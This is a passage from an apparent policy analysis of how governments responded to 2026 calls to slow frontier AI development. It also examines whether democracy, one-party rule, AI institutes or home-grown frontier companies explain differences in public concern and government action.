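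Other critics objected to where the idea came from. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Her worry is reasonable, because a company that can supply a government's slogan within four days may also have a lot of influence over its policy. But in previous years von der Leyen could just as easily have taken slogans from companies that wanted no restraint.

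The rest of the *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) gives some idea of how AI risk ranked against other issues. It calls reviving the economy "our number one priority", and its first part deals with energy prices, red tape and trade with China. By November, the economy had also become the main topic when European leaders discussed AI. They held their first in-depth discussion of it in Dublin on 13 November. Xinhua's headline on the meeting was about competitiveness, and von der Leyen talked about seven large computing centres and the €500 billion or more that Europe needed for technological independence.

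### Britain, Canada and the quieter governments

In her speech, von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners on AI safety, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Neither country used her language about pacing as prominently.

In Kingdon's terms, Britain had a solution ready when the shock came, ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government was unwilling to adopt it. A minister had warned of losing control of AI the year before, so a government can accept a warning and still reject the proposed remedy. The British government may nonetheless have agreed with von der Leyen, since it could oppose a ban and also want slower development.

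Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in Strasbourg for von der Leyen's address, in which she offered Canada associate membership of the EU and an alliance on technology. Canada later signed the Paris Call. Its parliament had heard a lot about superintelligence by then, but its government also had strong diplomatic reasons to side with Europe that autumn, so it is hard to tell how much its signature reflected concern about AI.

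Press accounts of those two weeks are mostly about Washington and Brussels, with little or nothing on Tokyo, New Delhi, Brasília or the Gulf capitals. English-language newspapers may have missed some responses, for example if a Japanese minister answered a reporter's question. But a government that wanted the world to know it favoured slowing down would have had no trouble getting attention that month, and none of these governments seems to have tried hard.

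These governments can hardly have missed the news. A photograph with Kahn's article shows that Altman had appeared before the United Nations Security Council by late September. The council's elected members in 2026 included Bahrain, Colombia and Panama, so the subject had reached at least one Gulf government and two in Latin America at the highest diplomatic level. However, diplomats can listen to a warning without their governments having to respond.

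India's silence is the least surprising. Its government had been counting on huge investments in data centres since the New Delhi summit in February. Endorsing a slowdown seven months later would have meant telling investors that the product they were building for should arrive later. Japan's silence is harder to explain. Its public is fairly relaxed about AI, which gave ministers little reason to speak, but the German public is similarly relaxed, and von der Leyen, a former German minister, spoke anyway.

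### Whether caution is cheaper without a laboratory

Slower AI development would mostly hurt the countries where frontier companies earn their money and pay their taxes, while any reduction in catastrophic risk would benefit every country. Suppose the lower risk is worth 20 to each country, but the harm from slower development is 100 for a country with frontier laboratories and 5 for a country that only buys AI. The first country would lose 80 overall and the second would gain 15, so the first government would oppose a slowdown and the second would support it, even if they agreed exactly about the danger.

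If this is what happened in September, the American and European responses are weak evidence of which leaders were more worried. A leader who has decided not to compete at the frontier gives up little by asking the competitors to slow down, and companies at home gain time. Von der Leyen came close to making this argument herself when she said that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it.

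Guancha's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美* ("Von der Leyen wants to give up chasing China and the US", 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Politico report, describes how European AI companies disagreed in October over whether Europe should build its own frontier models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, argued in a widely read essay that Europe must either build its own frontier AI or surrender. He warned that if Europe only built applications on foreign models, it would get the leftovers and a serious trade imbalance. Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL, a German translation company, also wanted Europe to have its own models, because companies were already spending money on American AI that they used to spend on engineers. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells AI to lawyers, sided with von der Leyen, thinking it unrealistic to start a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now.

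Guancha described the dispute as almost entirely about money and dependence. The danger of frontier models came up only in passing, in connection with their ability to exploit software flaws. Five weeks after the speech, the debate in Europe was about who would profit from frontier AI, and hardly anyone was discussing how fast it should advance. This roughly matches the decline in attention that Downs described, though it doesn't prove that officials had stopped working on the risk.

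The Commission was more than a customer. In July it had started a €30 billion plan for the seven computing centres, and a group of companies led by Italy's Domyn was training a frontier model to work in all the EU's official languages. Nicole Lemke of interface, a European technology think tank, gave a reason unrelated to winning a race for keeping some of this capacity. People learn to evaluate powerful models partly by building them, so if Europe left the frontier entirely, it might find it harder to check whether anyone else was pacing its development.

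The theory that governments favour caution when they have little to lose also fails to explain why Japan, India, Brazil and the Gulf states did not join Brussels in welcoming a slowdown, since they have none of the leading frontier laboratories either. Several things could have held them back. A slowdown would delay the medical and economic benefits they hope for. Their support would have done little to slow American companies, and it would have annoyed the Trump administration. Some of these countries also have money in a frontier laboratory, since MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, and SoftBank of Japan both own part of OpenAI.

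Economic interest doesn't explain France's position well either. France has Mistral, the European company with the most to lose from slower AI progress, yet President Macron initiated the Paris Call. The original calls for slower progress also came from people who ran two of the companies that would bear most of the cost. The economic cost of caution probably explains part of Washington's refusal, but it doesn't predict which other governments will speak up.

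### From the Paris Call to the United Nations

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

This group is far smaller than the one that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A text about danger attracts fewer governments than one about opportunity, but the New Delhi text also had months of preparation and a large summit behind it, which probably explains some of the difference.

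The signers promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could lead companies to disclose such incidents sooner. According to Reuters, OpenAI's officials had known about the spring incident for weeks before outside researchers made it public. The promise on testing requires very little of the two leading laboratories that signed, because Amodei and Altman had both said in September that they would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, without that qualification. The call also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it would be difficult to show that anyone had broken it.

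Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had told governments in July not to wait, called on them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He has no power to enforce that deadline. The Security Council can bind UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and in September both had rejected calls to slow down.

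Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance will be held in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year. At the first, developing countries wanted access to AI more than protection from it. They make up most of the UN's members and may well want money and computing power in return for agreeing to limits.

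Publications by the Chinese state and Party, including the *Qiushi* essay, had become more explicit about loss of control, even though Beijing refused to slow down. If both China and the United States say they can't slow down alone, a framework covering both would answer Bessent's objection. Altman had asked governments for help with this, but they had done less about it than about any other part of his request.

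Almost nothing in these responses was binding by the end of November. The AI safety bills in Congress had not become law, and the EU's AI law predated the warnings. The slowdowns that did take place were voluntary decisions by companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation and announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

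## Whether political institutions explain the differences

People in democracies might worry more about AI than people in authoritarian states do, because they can read alarming stories about it, complain freely and vote for someone who promises to act. Politics could also affect attention to AI risk in less obvious ways. The table lists four ideas and what each predicts.

| Idea | Prediction |
|---|---|
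| Free media and elections raise concern | People in democracies worry more than people in equally rich autocracies, and their politicians respond |
| One-party rule hides worry but speeds up action | People in one-party states tell pollsters less than they fear, and their leaders regulate early |
| Expert bodies inside government raise attention | Politicians take AI risk more seriously once their government has an AI institute |
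| Frontier companies make governments reluctant | Governments with such companies at home resist limits on AI, and other governments favour them |

Several of these explanations can apply at once. The United States has competitive elections, a government AI institute and most of the leading companies, so it has reasons both to act on AI risk and not to.

### Rich autocracies are scarce in surveys

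Testing whether democracy makes people worry about AI would require comparing democracies and autocracies with similar incomes. A standard measure for distinguishing them is the Liberal Democracy Index from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to score countries from 0 to 1. Scores are higher where elections are fair, people can speak freely, and courts and legislatures can restrain the government.

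V-Dem's data also sort countries into four types. Liberal and electoral democracies both hold free and fair elections, but only liberal ones have strong checks on those in power. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the national leadership. By this measure, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025.

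The line between democracy and autocracy is blurred. India is a competitive democracy by the simpler test of whether the opposition can win a national election, but V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, along with Singapore and Hungary. V-Dem also puts Indonesia and Mexico in this category, but so close to the line that they could be democracies.

The next table applies this classification, together with the World Bank's income groups, to two large surveys. "Rich" means high-income.

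| | Pew, 2025 | University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich democracies | 15 | 33 |
| Rich autocracies | 1 (Hungary) | 4 (Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates) |
| Middle-income democracies | 5 (Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa) | 5 (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Nigeria, South Africa) |
| Middle-income autocracies | 4 (India, Indonesia, Mexico, Türkiye) | 5 (China, Egypt, India, Mexico, Türkiye) |
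| Low-income countries | 0 | 0 |

Most of the countries in both surveys are rich democracies, so the effects of wealth and democracy are very hard to separate. Public First's survey has the same problem. Of the 15 countries that GZERO Media lists, Singapore is the only rich autocracy.

The middle-income countries in Pew's survey allow a rough comparison. On average, 34% of people were mainly concerned about AI in the five democracies and 28% in the four autocracies, as expected if free media and elections raise concern. But leaving out Brazil halves the gap, and counting India as a democracy reduces it to about one point. Economics Observatory also notes that the least worried countries, which include South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria, differ in politics as well as in income and geography.

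The United States offers another test, because its institutions have changed quickly. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in a year and its rank from 20th to 51st. Americans' concern about AI held steady, at 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. This is only weak evidence against the idea that political institutions explain differences in concern, since opinions may take years to respond to institutional change, and Nord and colleagues found that American elections had hardly changed.

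### A regression on 47 countries

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used a regression to estimate how attitudes toward AI vary with democracy while holding income constant. They took the attitude data from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey and measured democracy with the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which runs from 0 to 10.

The study measured how far people accept AI, how trustworthy they think it is, and how willing they are to rely on it. The table shows the change in a country's average answer for each extra point on its democracy score.

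| Held constant | Acceptance | Seen as trustworthy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Income, age, sex and education | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| All of these and knowledge of AI | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

People in more democratic countries view AI less favorably, but accounting for income, age, sex and education removes about half of this association. After also accounting for knowledge of AI, the remaining effect on trust is too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on perceived trustworthiness remains but is modest. People in a country five points more democratic, roughly the distance from a semi-authoritarian system to a full democracy, would rate AI's trustworthiness 0.34 points lower on a seven-point scale.

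The result is similar with two other democracy indices, including V-Dem's. It is also similar with democracy scores from 2017, so recent AI systems can't have caused it by damaging democracy. The result gets stronger when Kiss and Rosa-García leave out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. But by V-Dem's classification, only five autocracies then remain among 43 countries, so the regression mostly compares stronger democracies with weaker ones.

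Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries, which found that people in flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI than people in full democracies but were no more likely to trust AI products. People's ideas about democracy may matter as well as their institutions. *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (2023) cites research showing that people who hold a liberal view of democracy are less willing to see AI used in government than people who would rather leave decisions to experts.

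The regression estimates the effects of 11 factors from only 47 countries, so small changes in the data could change the results. Income and democracy also partly explain the same pattern. Emerging economies accept and trust AI more than advanced ones do, and adding democracy to the regression shrinks that difference by a third to nearly a half. But adding emerging status shrinks the effect of democracy by about as much. When all the other factors are included, democracy is a somewhat stronger predictor than emerging status.

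The three outcomes don't measure worry, and someone can accept AI at work while fearing what it might do later. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with secretive governments get used to unexplained decisions, and so object less to AI whose decisions can't be explained. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### What the World Risk Poll found before ChatGPT

The World Risk Poll covers far more countries, including many poor ones. Gallup conducted it for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and asked whether AI would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Gallup described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own.

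The 2019 poll reached 154,195 people in 142 countries. Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020) reports that 47% of North Americans and 9% of Chinese people expected harm, and describes the West as more worried than the East. This pattern is consistent with the idea that democracy makes people worry about AI.

The 2021 results support that idea much less. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), which covers 125,911 people in 121 countries, 39% of respondents expected AI to help and 28% expected harm. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by the widest margins in South Korea, Japan, Finland, Sweden, China, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland. All of these except China are liberal democracies by V-Dem's measure. In the United States, 34% expected harm.

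Neighbouring countries with different political systems also gave similar answers.

| Country | Type in 2025 | AI will mostly harm, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 13% |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 13% |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 15% |
| Kenya | Electoral democracy (borderline) | 57% |
| Uganda | Electoral autocracy | 57% |
| Tanzania | Electoral autocracy | 62% |

Region predicts the answers far better than political system does. If political systems had a large effect, Japan's answers would be closer to those of other democracies than to China's, and Ugandans would be less worried than Kenyans.

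The relationship with income has also reversed. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* puts the share expecting harm at 35% in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income ones. A few years later, richer and more democratic countries had more doubts. Part of this reversal comes from the samples. The World Risk Poll included people without internet access, of whom only 28% expected AI to help, compared with 44% of people with access, while the survey behind the regression was online. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys, and many people now picture AI as a chatbot rather than a robot. But most countries kept the same political system, so political systems alone can't explain why the ranking changed.

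Religion divided people more clearly in 2021. Among those who called religion important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to help, compared with 48% of everyone else. The gap was just as wide among people who had both internet access and higher education. This may be one reason Americans, who are more religious than northern Europeans or East Asians, were warier of AI. But religious people may differ from others in ways the poll didn't measure.

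Free media and elections may therefore make people slightly less accepting of AI, but there is little sign that they make people worry about it. Nobody has tested whether they increase fear of losing control of AI.

### Whether one-party rule hides worry

People who worry about AI but are afraid to say so might tell a pollster that they have no opinion. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, tests for this kind of self-censorship by checking whether people answer "don't know" more often where liberal democracy is weaker. It also checks whether people who feel they must be careful when discussing politics give more uniform answers than others in the same country.

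The World Risk Poll allows a rough version of the "don't know" test for AI. In China, 28% had no opinion or didn't know, the same as in Sweden and fewer than in Iceland (36%), so Chinese respondents weren't avoiding the question. Some could still have hidden their worry by saying that AI would help, which this comparison can't detect.

In 2021, Gallup could ask people in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates about AI, but not about discrimination. The authorities apparently didn't consider AI a sensitive subject, so people had less reason to be afraid to talk about it.

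Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents were evidently willing to say that AI needs rules, although their government says so too. Vietnam, the other one-party state in recent surveys, was among the most optimistic countries in Public First's poll, but so were Nigeria and Brazil, which are democracies. People under one-party rule probably hide some worry about AI, but not enough to explain why these countries look so optimistic.

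One-party rule in China also hasn't produced especially early action on catastrophic risk. China's binding rules for AI services suggest that a one-party state can move quickly when it sees a threat to its control of information, but its framework on loss of control over AI is voluntary. The European Union has an AI law, which China still lacks, and V-Dem classifies every EU member except Hungary as a democracy. China's leaders may have the power to act early, but voters can't remove them if they act slowly.

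### The American midterms

Elections could still make politicians pay attention to AI risk, even if they don't make voters worry about it. For that to happen, candidates would have to believe that voters care about the risk, and the winners would have to do something about it.

In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates from both parties in the American midterms of November 2026 campaigning on job losses, power bills that people blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters might notice these near-term harms at home. Loss of control would have been much harder to campaign on.

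AI also seems to have changed few election results. Transformer, an AI policy publication, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That fits Gallup's finding that voters had other priorities.

An issue can affect politicians even if it doesn't decide elections, because they also worry about who will spend money against them next time. Transformer reports that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. Legislators may now be less afraid of offending the industry. But the Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so any group that mostly supported Democrats would have done well, whatever voters thought of AI.

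*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
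| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These proposals have little to do with what candidates talked about. Blocking a dangerous model won't lower electricity bills, and probably few voters asked for government evaluators inside AI companies. The ideas more likely came from specialists and campaigners, helped by the warnings in September.

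The election mattered mainly because it changed who controls Congress from January 2027. Transformer thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. If those are mostly about jobs and children, it will be fair to conclude that elections draw politicians' attention to the harms voters already see. The evidence so far points that way, and elections seem to have drawn much less attention to catastrophic risk.

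### Whether AI institutes cause attention or follow it

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, whose staff test advanced models and advise officials. These institutes could make ministers take AI risks seriously because the warnings come from the government's own experts rather than from companies or campaigners. But a government that sets one up must already be interested in the subject, so when a country has both an institute and ministers who take AI risks seriously, it isn't clear which came first.

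In Britain and the United States, attention to AI risk came before the AI safety institutes. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit and about six months after the extinction statement made headlines. Both renamed them when their priorities changed, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. If the institutes determined what governments cared about, new ministers would have found it harder to change the institutes' priorities.

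British legislators seem to have learned little from their country's AI institute. Most of those ControlAI met were only somewhat familiar with AI, even though the institute had existed for at least a year. The institute may influence ministers more, since they see its work directly. Peter Kyle, the minister who warned about loss of control in early 2025, was responsible for it.

Having an institute doesn't guarantee that a government will speak up, either. Japan and India both have one, but neither joined the European Commission in welcoming a slower pace of AI development in September 2026.

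China offers better evidence that expert bodies can draw political attention to AI risk, since Xi's language on safety may echo documents from the country's AI safety association. Advisers may have more influence where they have to persuade a few dozen decision-makers rather than a whole parliament.

Institutes probably give interested governments better information, but at least in the democracies they look more like a result of political attention than a cause of it. A clearer test would be a country that sets up an institute for another reason, such as joining an international network, and only later starts to discuss catastrophic risk.

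### Governments with frontier companies at home

Frontier companies may make governments reluctant to act, which would help explain why the United States and China both refused to slow down in September 2026. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most other governments stayed silent and France had a role in the Paris Call.

AI companies can also draw local politicians' attention to the risk, because their employees, critics and lobbyists are nearby. Senator Schiff represents California, where most of the American companies are based, yet he wants companies to get approval before they release advanced models. A senator concerned only with protecting local industry would be unlikely to propose this.

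The idea fits the evidence better if it concerns only international limits. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Having AI companies to protect could explain why the public and the government in both China and the United States are less keen on international rules, without ruling out regulation at home. But both countries are also great powers that resist outside constraints on many subjects. Neither has joined the International Criminal Court, for example, for reasons unrelated to AI companies.
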